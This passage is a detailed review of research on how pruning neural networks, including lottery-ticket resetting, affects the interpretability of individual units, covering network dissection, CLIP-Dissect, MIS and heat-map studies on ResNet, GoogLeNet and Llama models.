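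Frankle and Bau expected resetting to give the units more freedom than this, because it retrains them "nearly from initialization". But Frankle and colleagues had evidence that this freedom was limited. They trained the surviving weights once as part of the full network and once on their own after resetting, with the images in the same order both times, and compared the final values. When they reset ResNet-50 to its initial weights, the two sets of final values were as far apart as for a randomly chosen subnetwork. Resetting to later epochs brought them closer, and the improvement levelled off at epoch 4. A network reset to epoch 6 therefore tends to move towards a solution similar to the full network's.

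Some units may also have begun to specialise by epoch 6. In the AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues followed through training, detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 steps of 256 images, or 2.6 million images. ImageNet has 1.2 million images, so six epochs come to more than 7 million. The comparison is rough because the networks and training images differ, but it suggests that epoch 6 is later in a unit's development than "nearly from initialization" implies.

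A change of concept can also be minor. The invented unit described earlier had an IoU of 0.087 for "dog" and 0.074 for "animal muzzle". A slight shift in its active regions would change its label, though a person looking at its images might notice no difference. Zhou and colleagues examined the 117 AlexNet units that changed concept during fine-tuning on scenes and found that most had moved to a visually related concept. The old and new concepts had similar shapes for 47 units, similar textures for 31 and similar colours for 18. Another 13 moved to a similar type of object, and only eight showed no clear pattern. Frankle and Bau did not sort the changes in this way, so a change from "dog" to "cat" counts the same in their figures as one from "dog" to "grass".

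### How much would the units change without pruning?

Retraining may account for some of the 44% of units that lost or changed their concept. Frankle and Bau retrained each network after every round of pruning, and retraining can change units even when no weights are removed. Training presents the images in a random order and usually alters them at random, for example by cropping, so two runs from the same weights do not end with the same network.

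Separating the effect of removing weights from the effect of retraining would require a baseline without pruning. An experimenter could make two copies of the unpruned network at epoch 6, train both to the end with different random orders, and dissect them to see how many units differ. If 82% of the interpretable units in one copy were also interpretable in the other, and 72% of those had the same concept, then 59% would stay interpretable and keep their concept. That is close to the 56% in the pruned networks, so retraining would account for almost all of the change. If the shares were 98% and 95%, then 93% would stay interpretable and keep their concept, and removing weights would account for most of the change.

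Frankle and Bau report no such baseline. Comparing their three unpruned networks with one another could not replace it, because they started from different random weights, so the hundredth unit in one has no particular connection to the hundredth unit in another.

The graphs hint that retraining matters a good deal. The axis for units that remain interpretable is marked only up to 90%, and the axis for units that keep their concept only up to 77.5%. If the plotted values stay near those limits, a substantial fraction of units had already changed when the networks had lost few weights, and removing most of the remaining weights would have lowered both percentages by only about ten more points. This is an inference from the axes, since Frankle and Bau give exact shares for only one level of pruning.

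*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* also suggests that unpruned copies would differ. The researchers trained pairs of ResNet-50 copies on data in different random orders, then blended the final weights of each pair in varying proportions. If the error stayed low throughout the blend, they considered training stable, meaning that both copies had reached essentially the same solution. Training was stable for unpruned copies only if they separated at epoch 18 or later, so two copies made at epoch 6 would reach different solutions. Heavily pruned networks became stable much earlier, at about epoch 5, so they may be more repeatable than unpruned ones. The test measures error, not the concepts that units match, so it cannot supply the missing baseline.

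Whether pruning appears to harm or help a network's units can depend on the baseline. Zhang measured how well the most important late units of a vision transformer, a more recent type of image network, separated one class of image from the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After losing 70% of its weights and being fine-tuned, the network scored 0.791. That was lower than the original network's 0.853, but slightly higher than the 0.773 of an unpruned network that went through the same fine-tuning.

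The missing baseline is a smaller problem for the total number of interpretable units. When Zhou and colleagues repeatedly trained an AlexNet from new random weights, they got similar totals each time, so there is little reason to think that retraining alone would change the total much. Retraining could still shift the total slightly and hide a small effect of pruning in the opposite direction.

### Does "no decline" mean "no relationship"?

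Frankle and Bau conclude that weights that are superfluous for accuracy are also superfluous for interpretability, because they saw no decline in interpretability in three networks until accuracy fell. To conclude that there is "no relationship", they would have to show that any effect is too small to matter, and the absence of a visible decline does not show that.

The standard way to show it is an equivalence test. A researcher first decides how large a difference would matter, then checks whether the data exclude anything larger. For example, suppose a change of 50 interpretable units in either direction would matter. Subtracting the original count from the count at 16.8% remaining gives one difference for each network. Let the three differences have mean d and standard deviation s. The test passes if the whole interval

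d ± 2.92 × s / √3

lies between −50 and 50, where 2.92 is the value that the usual 5% test prescribes for three observations. If d is 0 and s is 20, the interval runs from −34 to 34 and the test passes. If s is 40, it runs from −67 to 67 and the test fails, even though the average change is exactly zero. With three networks, the answer depends heavily on how much they vary. Frankle and Bau report no equivalence test and do not print the counts that anyone else would need to run one.

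The curves still provide more information than a single comparison, because each of the three networks went through eight rounds of pruning before accuracy fell, giving 24 pruned networks in the flat part of the graph. If pruning steadily created or destroyed interpretable units, the effect should have accumulated over those rounds and made all three curves slope. The 24 networks are not independent, since each round builds on the last, so a slight drift could still have gone unnoticed, although a large one would have been visible.

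The number of interpretable units could also have stayed flat while polysemantic units stopped responding to some of their concepts, since network dissection can count such units as interpretable. The IoU scores might have revealed this change, but Frankle and Bau reported only how many units counted as interpretable.

Retraining also limits the conclusion. The experiment compares networks that were each fully trained, some with most of their weights fixed at zero. It shows that a network with 16.8% of its weights can learn as many interpretable units as one with all of them. This does not establish that removing weights leaves existing units unchanged, and the turnover among units makes that doubtful for these networks.

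Frankle and Bau acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning might give a different result. They suggest that resetting the weights may help a network find new interpretable units suited to its smaller size, in which case fine-tuning would produce fewer. They also suggest that fine-tuning may produce more, because it preserves the units that the unpruned network already had.

They also leave open how filter pruning affects interpretability. Removing whole filters might make a network less interpretable, because it would have fewer units for developing intermediate representations. But they cite an argument by Liu and colleagues that the removed filters may never have been necessary. In that case, the number of interpretable units would stay the same, and their share would rise because the network would have fewer units.

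Frankle and Bau studied only ResNet-50 and note that it would be valuable to test other networks. All three copies learned the same task from the same images, and the researchers dissected only the last group of layers. Earlier layers, where colours and textures are more common, might respond differently. Frankle and Bau also report the share of weights remaining for the whole network but not for each layer. If the cut-off applied across the whole network, as it does in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, some layers lost a larger share than others. The dissected units may therefore have kept much more or much less than 16.8% of their incoming weights when accuracy began to fall.

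These limits matter less for Frankle and Bau's claim that pruning did not make the networks more interpretable than for the claim that it has no effect at all. On their measure, a network that became much more interpretable as it lost weights should have shown a visible rise in at least one of the two counts. Showing that pruning has no effect requires evidence against small changes in both directions, which three networks can hardly provide.

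### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication, pruning ResNet-50 by the same method and dissecting its units. Several later studies share parts of the design.

In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) also trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and removed 20% of its weights per round until almost none were left. But they kept the trained values of the surviving weights and restarted only the learning-rate schedule. They judged interpretability by checking whether heat maps of the pixels that drive a prediction highlighted the object, so they did not test whether individual units match concepts.

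*Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods* (2023) examines whether networks pruned with the lottery-ticket method rely on the same pixels and concepts as the original. Its question is similar to Frankle and Bau's about consistency, but it examines the reasons for a prediction rather than counting interpretable units.

Two other studies do examine units. Von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, pruned GoogLeNet and used the Mechanistic Interpretability Score (MIS), an automated estimate of how well an observer could tell from example images which new images activate a unit. *Concept-Monitor* (2023), which follows the concepts that units match during training, cites Frankle and Bau's result as related work. Its lottery-ticket experiment resets the surviving weights to their random starting values,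 whereas Frankle and Bau reset them to values from early in training. With this reset, researchers can examine how removing weights affects units before any retraining.

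## Can removing weights create interpretable units without further training?

In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng pruned networks, reset every surviving weight to its random starting value, and counted the interpretable units. The count rose as they removed more weights. Because the surviving weights had been reset, only the removals can have caused the rise.

They used ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and cars. At each of eight stages, they trained the network for 160 epochs, removed 40% of the remaining weights and reset the others to their initial random values. This left 60% of the weights after one stage, 13% after four and 1.7% after eight. They labelled the units after each reset, before training resumed. The trained network's accuracy fell from 94.32% at stage 0 to 91.18% after eight stages,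 but these figures are not for the reset networks whose units they labelled.

### How CLIP-Dissect labels a unit

Khan and colleagues measured interpretability with a method that Oikarinen and Weng (2022) introduced in *CLIP-Dissect*. It relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and text into lists of numbers. CLIP's training makes the two lists similar when the text describes the image. The method has three steps:

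1. Compare every image in a test collection with every concept on a list, using CLIP. This gives a table of how well each concept describes each image.
2. Run the same images through the network under study and average each unit's activation over all positions, which gives one number per unit per image.
3. Give each unit the concept that best fits its pattern of activation across the images.

Oikarinen and Weng tried four ways of measuring the fit in step 3 and preferred one called SoftWPMI, which Khan and colleagues also used. It scores concept t for unit k as

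score(k, t) = log p(t | B_k) − log p(t)

Here B_k is the set of images that activate the unit most, in practice the top 100, with slightly less weight on the lower-ranked ones. The first term uses a probability from CLIP to measure how well the concept describes those images. The second uses the average of that probability over all units in the layer, so it penalises concepts that fit every unit. If "outdoors" describes every unit's top images equally well, the two terms cancel and the score is zero. If the probability for "red" is eight times higher for one unit than the layer's average, that unit scores log 8, or about 2.1.

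Unlike network dissection, the method needs no marked regions, so Khan and colleagues used only Broden's images and its concept names. (Another appendix of the same paper mentions CIFAR-100 images for this experiment, which conflicts with the description of the set-up.)

Oikarinen and Weng say the method's main limitation is that it ignores where in an image a unit is active. It can therefore confuse a concept with whatever usually accompanies it. It labelled one early unit of ResNet-152 "underwater" when "blue" was probably closer, and another "zebra" when it was probably detecting stripes. It also missed a unit that responded to white backgrounds, though it identified several other colour units correctly.

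CLIP-Dissect labels units well where the correct label is known. In the final layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where each unit represents one class, it picked the correct class name out of 1,000 for 95% of units. For randomly chosen units across five layers of two networks, evaluators who saw the ten images that most activated each unit gave the labels an average score of 0.655, where 1 means that most of the images match. The labels fit less well for images that activate a unit less strongly. Even for the most interpretable units, many images in the top 1% and 5% of activations showed quite different things, although colour labels fit better than object labels.

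Oikarinen and Weng counted a unit as interpretable if its label scored above 0.16, because evaluators gave such labels an average rating of at least 0.75. By that standard, 77.8% of the ResNet-50 units were interpretable. Khan and colleagues do not state the cut-off they used in the pruning experiment. The evaluators judged units from trained networks, so a score of 0.16 may not mean the same thing in a random network.

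### More colours, fewer textures

Khan and colleagues found that the share of interpretable units in layer 4, the last of ResNet-18's four groups of layers, increased over successive stages of pruning and resetting. They also show units that matched no concept after the first stage but matched simple concepts, such as colours, by the end of the fourth. The number of texture units fell over the same stages. Khan and colleagues suggest that pruning removes connections that harm the network, which leaves some units responding to simple concepts before any training.

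Khan's master's thesis on *Concept-Monitor* (2023) puts the conclusion more strongly, stating that lottery-ticket pruning "encodes concepts in the pruning mask". But another experiment in *Concept-Monitor* suggests that the new units do not resemble those that training produces, although they might be expected to if the mask encodes concepts. In layer 4 of an unpruned ResNet-18 trained fully on CIFAR-10, only two interpretable units matched colours, while 15 matched dogs, 11 cars and 10 cats. The colour units found after pruning might still be an early step towards those object units, but when the researchers followed a ResNet-18 through training on scenes, its units began with lines, patterns and textures, and pruning made textures rarer. This comparison is imperfect because the scene network learned a different task.

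### How a mask can carry information from training

Khan and colleagues take their explanation from *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019), which argues that choosing which weights to remove is itself a form of training. (This is Hattie Zhou, not the Bolei Zhou of the network dissection papers.)

Suppose training shrinks one weight from 0.30 to 0.01 and increases another from 0.05 to 0.40. Magnitude pruning sets the first to zero, close to its trained value. It keeps the second, which the reset returns to 0.05. The reset therefore undoes the growth of the surviving weights, but the mask preserves much of the shrinkage of the pruned ones.

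To test this account, Zhou and colleagues varied the values at which they froze the removed weights. The retrained network was usually less accurate when they froze these weights at their initial values instead of at zero. When they zeroed only the removed weights that had shrunk during training and froze the rest at their initial values, the network did as well as with ordinary pruning at low sparsity and better at high sparsity. Zeroing the same number of removed weights chosen at random gave lower accuracy, and zeroing those that had grown gave even lower accuracy. The benefit therefore depended on which weights were zeroed as well as how many.

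Zhou and colleagues then tested masks without retraining the network. An untrained network recognises handwritten digits with about 10% accuracy, which is chance. Applying an ordinary magnitude mask from a trained copy raised this to nearly 40%, with the remaining weights still at their random initial values. They call a mask that lifts an untrained network above chance a "supermask". A mask that kept only weights that were large after training and had not changed sign reached about 80% on the digits and 24% on CIFAR-10, where chance is also 10%.

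The researchers found better supermasks by training the mask directly while keeping the weights frozen. They also rescaled the remaining weights to compensate for the missing ones and replaced each weight with a constant of the same sign. With these changes, the best masks reached 98.0% accuracy on the digits and 76.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.7% and 78.3% for ordinary training of the same networks. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) proves that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork roughly as accurate as any given target network with bounded weights. According to *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024), Ferbach and colleagues later proved a version for convolutional networks.

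Masks can therefore store much of what a network learns, and calling the networks in *Concept-Monitor* "untrained" is slightly misleading, since training each mask took at least 160 epochs. But the supermask experiments measured accuracy and did not examine whether any unit became easier to label.

### Would a random mask do the same?

The rise in interpretable units could have come from the choice of which weights to remove, or just from having fewer weights. To separate the two, an experimenter would apply a random mask to the same initial weights, removing as many from each layer as the original mask did, and label the units again. Khan and colleagues report no such control. Zhou and colleagues tested random masks and found that accuracy stayed at chance, but this doesn't rule out interpretable units, because a network can have units that respond to colours and still classify images at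 random.

Chance could plausibly produce colour units. In the usual version of ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, each unit in the first layer has 27 incoming weights, one for each of three colours at nine positions. If pruning were even across layers, three or four of these would remain after four stages. Suppose a unit keeps two positive weights for red and a negative one for green. It will respond most to red areas, though nobody has trained it to. Detecting a texture is harder because the unit has to compare neighbouring positions with fewer weights. This would produce the pattern Khan and colleagues saw, with more colours and fewer textures.

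The explanation is less convincing for layer 4, where most units start with 4,608 incoming weights. Pruning every layer equally would leave each of these units with about 600 weights after four stages and 77 after eight. A first-layer preference for red would have to persist through a lot of random mixing to show up there. The actual numbers could be quite different, since magnitude pruning often removes more from some layers than others, and Khan and colleagues do not report what share of weights remains in each layer.

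CLIP-Dissect may add to the effect. It averages each unit's activation over the whole image, and for a single filter without a ReLU this average depends almost entirely on the image's average colour, because differences between neighbouring positions cancel out. With the ReLU and the later layers they don't cancel completely, but the measure still gives colour an advantage over pattern. The scores also depend on how much the units of a layer differ from one another. If all units had the same top 100 images, every concept would score zero for every unit. A mask that made random units differ more in which images they respond to could therefore raise the count even if it carried no information from training.

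An untrained AlexNet came last in both of Bau and colleagues' rankings, so random weights alone seem to produce few interpretable units. However, that comparison used network dissection and involved no pruning. The experiment shows that removing weights can change the labels of untrained units, but showing that the new labels come from training would require the random-mask control, preferably on several networks.

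### Why the ResNet-50 count could still stay flat

Frankle and Bau found that pruning did not increase the number of interpretable units before accuracy fell, but they dissected ResNet-50 after retraining. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mask raises the share of interpretable units in an untrained network from 5% to 15%, and that training then brings both the pruned and the unpruned network to 45%. Counting only after training would miss the threefold increase. Training creates most interpretable units, so a small increase beforehand need not affect the final number.

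The experiments also used different networks, images, measures and reset points. Even if every detail had matched, the rise reported in *Concept-Monitor* would not support Hypothesis B, which predicts more interpretable units in a pruned network that still does its task well. To test that prediction, Khan and colleagues would have needed to count units again after retraining at each stage.

### A toy network whose features are known

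In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) ran a version of the missing control on networks small enough to read directly. Their networks learn a logical formula made of clauses, each containing four true-or-false variables. The formula is true if all four variables in at least one clause are true. A matrix C₀ scrambles the variables before they reach a layer of hidden units with weights W₁, imitating the earlier layers of a deeper network.

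The entries of W₁ look like noise because they apply to scrambled inputs. The product C₁ = W₁C₀ shows how strongly each hidden unit responds to each original variable. A unit that counts towards "yes" detects a clause if its entries in C₁ are positive for all four of the clause's variables. For units that count towards "no", the corresponding pattern is one positive entry and three negative ones. Bebchuk and Shavit call these patterns codes, and a near-code has at most one wrong entry. One unit can carry codes for several clauses, so a code is closer to a feature than to an interpretable unit.

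A small invented example shows how removing a weight can create a code. A hidden unit receives four scrambled inputs, each a sum or difference of the variables a, b, c and d:

| Scrambled input | Weight in W₁ |
|---|---|
| a + b + c + d | 0.5 |
| a − b + c − d | 0.2 |
| a + b − c − d | −0.1 |
| a − b − c + d | 0.4 |

Collecting the terms gives the unit entries in C₁ of 1.0 for a, −0.2 for b, 0.4 for c and 0.8 for d. One sign is wrong, so this is a near-code. If training shrinks the last weight and pruning removes it, the reset unit has entries of 0.6, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4, which is an exact code. Removing the first weight instead gives 0.5, −0.7, −0.1 and 0.3, with two signs wrong.

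Bebchuk and Shavit saw this effect in a representative run. They kept the 25% of weights in W₁ that were largest after training and reset them to their initial values. The resulting network had more codes than the unmasked initial network, and its accuracy was 0.856 before any retraining. Retraining raised accuracy to 0.963, close to the unpruned network's 0.978.

A separate experiment compared random masks with masks from a trained network. Each mask removed half the weights of a layer with 32 hidden units, and those from the trained network kept the weights whose removal would do the most harm. The results are averages over five random seeds and three kinds of scrambling. The middle columns describe the network before it trains with the mask, and the third column covers only the places where that network later forms an exact code.

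| Network | Near-codes, all places | Near-codes, places that later hold a code | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 38.9% | 59.4% | 0.771 |
| Random mask | 37.0% | 54.6% | 0.736 |
| Trained mask, initial weights | 37.1% | 69.3% | 0.767 |
| Trained mask, weights from epoch 10 | 39.4% | 78.9% | 0.769 |

With the initial weights, the random and trained masks left almost the same share of near-codes, and neither share was higher than in the unpruned network. However, the trained mask's near-codes were in more useful places. A trained mask can therefore carry information without increasing the total, so a rising count is a poor test for that information. For the same reason, if a random mask produced the same count as the trained mask in *Concept-Monitor*'s ResNet-18, that alone would not show that the trained mask carries no information.

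Early features influence but do not fully determine which codes survive. Among the places that the trained mask supported, those that kept a code through training had started closer to it than those that lost one. Places on crowded units, with many competing near-codes, were less likely to end with a code. Bebchuk and Shavit call early closeness necessary but not sufficient. "Necessary" seems too strong, since about 41% of the places that ended with a code in the unpruned network had started with at least two wrong entries. Codes also moved between units during retraining. The pruned network with initial weights recovered 53% of the unpruned network's codes on the same unit, compared with 20% for a random mask, and other codes reappeared on different units.

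Bebchuk and Shavit also tried to predict good masks from the early features. Ranking places by how close they were to a code, and how fast they were approaching one, recovered more exact codes than ranking weights by magnitude, but improved accuracy only slightly. Ranking by magnitude did as well later in training, once the weights needed for the codes had grown large. In wider networks, with 128 or 256 hidden units, the choice of method made little difference to accuracy. Bebchuk and Shavit expect masks to preserve early versions of features in other networks too, but they don't claim that these particular codes will carry over, since the codes depend on the logical task.

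## Do other networks, pruning methods and measures give the same answer?

Frankle and Bau's finding that the number of interpretable units stays flat until accuracy falls comes from one network, one way of retraining and one measure. In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, Von Rad and Seuffert pruned a different network, GoogLeNet, fine-tuned it instead of resetting its weights, and scored its units with MIS instead of network dissection. They also tried filter pruning, which Frankle and Bau had left open. They found no significant relationship between MIS and the share of the network they removed, but how much this adds to Frankle and Bau's finding depends on what MIS measures.

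### How MIS scores a unit

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced MIS as the "Machine Interpretability Score" (von Rad and Seuffert write "Mechanistic"). It automates a test that Borowski and colleagues designed for people. A participant sees one set of photographs that activate a unit strongly and another set that activate it weakly. They then see two new photographs, one from each extreme, and choose which one belongs with the strongly activating set. Someone who understands what the unit responds to should usually choose correctly, while guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

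MIS replaces the participant with DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people. Call the strongly activating set E⁺ and the weakly activating set E⁻. For a new image q, let s(q, E) be its average similarity to the images in a set. The calculation first finds how much better q fits the strongly activating set:

Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

It then compares the strongly activating new image q⁺ with the weakly activating one q⁻:

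p = σ((Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)) / 0.16)

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. A unit's MIS is the average of p over 20 such tasks with different images. (Zimmermann and colleagues print 0.16 as a multiplier. DreamSim similarities are cosines, so multiplying would keep every score below 0.66, yet some units score 0.99. They presumably divide by it.)

Suppose a unit responds only to cats. A new cat photograph has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strongly activating set and 0.3 to the weakly activating set, so Δ(q⁺) is 0.3. If the other new photograph is equally similar to both sets, Δ(q⁻) is 0 and p is 0.87. Now suppose the unit also responds to the fronts of cars, which make up half of its strongly activating set. The cat photograph still has a similarity of 0.6 to the cats but only 0.3 to the cars, so its average similarity to the strongly activating set falls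 to 0.45 and p falls to 0.72.

MIS can therefore detect a change that a network dissection count would miss. If pruning removed the unit's response to cars, its MIS would rise, but network dissection would count it as interpretable both before and after. This makes MIS a better test of Hypothesis B, which predicts that pruning clarifies units while accuracy holds. MIS also needs no list of concepts, so a unit that detects something without a label in Broden can still score well. However, MIS uses only the images with the most extreme activations, so it would also miss the cars if they activated the unit only moderately.

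MIS agrees well with people's performance on the test. Zimmermann and colleagues compared it with earlier human results for 767 units from nine networks, with about 30 participants per unit. The correlation was 0.80, close to their estimated maximum of 0.82 given the noise in the human results. They then used MIS to predict new results for the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring previously untested units in each of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The high-scoring units had an average score of 0.99 and the low-scoring ones about 0.6, and 236 new participants did about as well on each group as predicted.

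The human results come from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), which also tested whether units that are seldom active are easier to understand. The researchers found no meaningful relation, though one seemed plausible because a seldom active unit might respond to one very particular thing. Pruning might make a unit respond to fewer images, but this evidence suggests that this alone would not make the unit easier to understand.

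### Pruning GoogLeNet in three ways

Von Rad and Seuffert applied weight pruning across the whole of GoogLeNet, removing the smallest weights first, and applied filter pruning layer by layer. Their third method, which they call Connection Sparsity, removes input channels, so a layer no longer receives input from some of the units before it. Those units remain in the network, and because GoogLeNet has parallel branches that share inputs, a unit disconnected from one branch can still feed another. Like weight pruning, this method reduces the fan-in of units without deleting them, but like filter pruning, it removes weights in whole blocks.

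Without retraining, accuracy dropped sharply as more weights were pruned, but about 50 epochs of retraining restored most of it. Pruning 89% of the weights in one step and then retraining gave 66% accuracy on ImageNet, while pruning the same share in repeated rounds gave 68%. Removing input channels preserved accuracy best, and it was the only method that still worked well when the choice of what to remove was random.

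They report that a network with 80% of its parameters removed by input channel was more accurate than the original, at 70.5%. But the pruned network had trained for 50 more epochs. With the same extra training, the unpruned GoogLeNet reached 72.1%, 1.6 points more than the pruned one. With 60% of parameters removed, the network reached 72.3%, about the same as the unpruned network with extra training. The three hypotheses make different predictions in the range where pruning leaves accuracy intact, which for this method therefore ends somewhere between 60% and 80% of parameters removed.

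### What does a correlation of 0.092 rule out?

The correlation between the pruning rate and a network's average MIS was 0.092, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Von Rad and Seuffert do not state which networks they included. Their graph plots the unpruned GoogLeNet together with networks retrained after each of the three kinds of pruning and networks that lost filters or input channels without retraining. If the correlation pools the same networks, it mixes working networks with ones that classify at random. Only one of the eight series of pruned networks comes from weight pruning, so the result is weak evidence about weight pruning in particular.

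Pooling can also hide opposite effects. Suppose MIS rose with pruning from 0.70 to 0.73 in the retrained networks and fell from 0.70 to 0.67 in the others. If the groups were the same size, the pooled correlation would be about zero. A correlation would also fail to show that a score rose under moderate pruning and fell under heavy pruning.

The paper also does not give the number of networks, which affects how precise the correlation is. With 30 independent networks, a correlation of 0.092 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.28 to 0.44, which is compatible with a moderate rise in MIS, a slight fall or no change. The correlation therefore does not establish "no relationship", and neither did Frankle and Bau's results from three networks.

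The marks on the graph's MIS axis run only from 0.66 to 0.74, but MIS averages vary little between networks in general. When Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, the averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. By that standard, a spread of 0.08 among versions of one network is large, and the pruning rate explains almost none of it.

GoogLeNet ranked first among the 835 networks, with an average MIS of about 0.91, but every mark on von Rad and Seuffert's axis is below the lowest average in that ranking. They must have calculated the score differently, perhaps with other images, another calibration or a different choice of layers. This need not affect comparisons between their own networks, but the human tests of MIS may not apply to their version.

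Their results for GoogLeNet's final layer also raise doubts. Each unit there represents one class, so the images that activate it most strongly should mostly show that class and be easy to match. Yet this layer's MIS was low in all the networks. Von Rad and Seuffert checked whether units for well-recognised classes scored higher, but in the three pruned networks they examined, all correlations between a class's accuracy and its unit's MIS were below 0.09. Zimmermann and colleagues left out the first and last layers of each network, so their results do not show whether MIS normally behaves this way.

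MIS might also change because a pruned network is less accurate or has trained for longer, even if removing weights made no unit easier or harder to interpret. Across the 835 networks, more accurate ones tended to have lower MIS, with a correlation of about −0.5. Similarly, during a single ResNet-50 training run, average MIS jumped to about 0.93 in the first epoch and then declined as accuracy rose. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as those for colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones. A pruned network might therefore score higher because it lost accuracy, or lower because it trained for longer. The MIS of the unpruned GoogLeNet trained for 50 extra epochs would have helped measure the effect of longer training, but von Rad and Seuffert report only that network's accuracy.

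Filter pruning might make the remaining units harder to interpret, because it narrows layers. Zimmermann and colleagues found that wider layers tend to have higher MIS, as one would expect if narrow layers force features to share units, though the relationship could have other causes, such as the position of wide layers in a network. Von Rad and Seuffert give no separate correlation for filter pruning, so Frankle and Bau's question about it remains open.

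Von Rad and Seuffert's summaries of their results differ somewhat. In the introduction, they write that MIS indicates that pruned networks "might become more interpretable", but warn about the scores in the final layer. In the abstract and results, and again in the abstract of a later version, they report no significant relationship. In the conclusion, they write that pruning strategies can have varying effects on interpretability but that MIS is not always informative. A correlation of 0.092 does not really support the introduction's more hopeful remark. It is consistent with the flat count that Frankle and Bau found, but too imprecise to confirm it.

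### Why can a network that guesses score well?

Some of the pruned GoogLeNets had high average MIS but an accuracy of about 0.1%, the same as guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Von Rad and Seuffert give the example of a network that mainly distinguishes colours. Its units would be easy to predict, since one would respond to red images and another to blue ones, but colour alone would not be enough to distinguish 1,000 kinds of object.

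A unit can score well on MIS even after pruning has damaged the network, because MIS takes the unit's images from that unit's own ranking and does not use the network's output. If pruning damages the earlier layers, a unit that used to detect dogs may no longer do so, but it will still respond more to some images than to others. If the images it now responds to most look alike, perhaps because they are all green, it will score well. Even the untrained ResNet-50 that Zimmermann and colleagues tested scored above chance, and its units depended heavily on colour. This fits *Concept-Monitor*, which found that pruned networks with their weights reset gained colour units before any retraining.

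MIS and network dissection describe what a unit responds to, but they don't show whether the rest of the network uses that response. If someone set all the outgoing weights of a cat-detecting unit to zero, the unit could no longer affect any prediction. Its activations would be unchanged, however, so it would keep the same MIS, and network dissection would give it the same label and IoU. To find out whether the network uses a unit, researchers have to intervene, as Bau and colleagues did when they switched off the units for snow and mountains and measured the effect on recognising ski resorts.

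A layer's score also depends on how a study treats units whose activation never changes. Zimmermann and colleagues exclude them because they have no behaviour to explain. Filter pruning can produce many such units, since a filter whose weights are all zero gives the same output for every image. If half the units in a layer became constant and the rest averaged 0.74, the layer would score 0.74 if the constant units were excluded and 0.62 if they were counted at the chance level of 0.5. Von Rad and Seuffert don't explain how they handled constant units.

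They conclude that the field needs measures that consider both how clear a network's decisions are and how good they are. But merging the two into one number would make the pruning question harder to answer, because testing Hypothesis B requires measuring them separately and comparing networks that perform equally well.

### Explanations of single predictions

Other studies of pruning explain a network's predictions instead of its units. In *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*, Ghosh and Batmanghelich pruned a ResNet that identified bird species and an Inception network that classified skin lesions, removing 10% of the remaining weights per round. After each round they fine-tuned the networks, then fitted a simple classifier that predicted the class from human-labelled concepts in the network's internal representation. For "house sparrow", the three concepts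 with the most weight were at first a grey breast, black upperparts and a brown main colour. With 23% of the network's weights remaining, they were a grey breast, a notched tail and a cone-shaped bill. Heat maps of the pixels behind a prediction also spread from the bird to the background. But the bird network's accuracy had already fallen from 84.8% to 48% when about 28% of its weights remained, so these changes may reflect a failing network more than the removal of surplus weights.

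Cassano and colleagues measured heat maps more systematically, by calculating how much of the heat fell on the labelled object. They found "sweet spots" where pruning improved both this score and accuracy, at 15% sparsity for ResNet-18 and 25.8% for ResNet-50. (Neither figure matches their stated procedure, since removing 20% of the remaining weights per round gives 20% sparsity and then 36%.) The vision transformer Swin had only a partial sweet spot, and another, ViT-B/32, had none. Beyond the sweet spots, the ResNets' heat-map scores stayed level or rose while accuracy fell, so a network can also score well on this measure without being accurate.

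A heat map combines many units according to their influence on one prediction, so a better heat map does not show that the units became clearer. Suppose a network has one unit that is active only on dogs and another that is active only on grass, and both contribute to the prediction "dog". If the dog unit supplies 60% of the heat, 60% falls on the dog. Pruning the connection from the grass unit to the prediction raises this to 100%. That would be a real improvement in how the network uses its units, but both units would respond exactly as before. Conversely, a unit could lose a distracting second meaning without changing the heat map for any prediction that does not depend on it.

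### Neurons in pruned language models

Large language models are expensive to retrain, so most methods prune them once without retraining them. This makes it easier to see what removing weights does to existing units, because no later training changes those units. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each neuron has an activation for every token.

Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution*, compared the activations of chosen neurons before and after pruning. They first prompt the model to pick out the words in a text that matter most for a task, such as judging whether a review is positive. They then look for neurons that are especially active on those words in the unpruned model, using the score

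score = activation on the important tokens / activation on all tokens

Finally, Ding and colleagues run the same text through the pruned model and compare the activations. In their main example, a neuron in layer 15 of Llama-2-7b is active on the word "badly" in a hotel review. Removing half of the model's weights with Wanda, which ranks weights by magnitude times input activation, reduced the neuron's activation on that word by 96%, from 0.2112 to 0.0084. They argue that such changes explain why pruned models do worse at classifying sentiment.

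The example shows that pruning can change what a neuron does, but not how common such changes are. The method also selects neurons because they are highly active on the important words in the unpruned model, so any change is more likely to lower those activations than raise them. A fairer comparison would also select neurons in the pruned model and check their activations in the original. A weaker response also doesn't make a neuron less interpretable, because if all its activations shrank by the same proportion, it would still respond to the same words.

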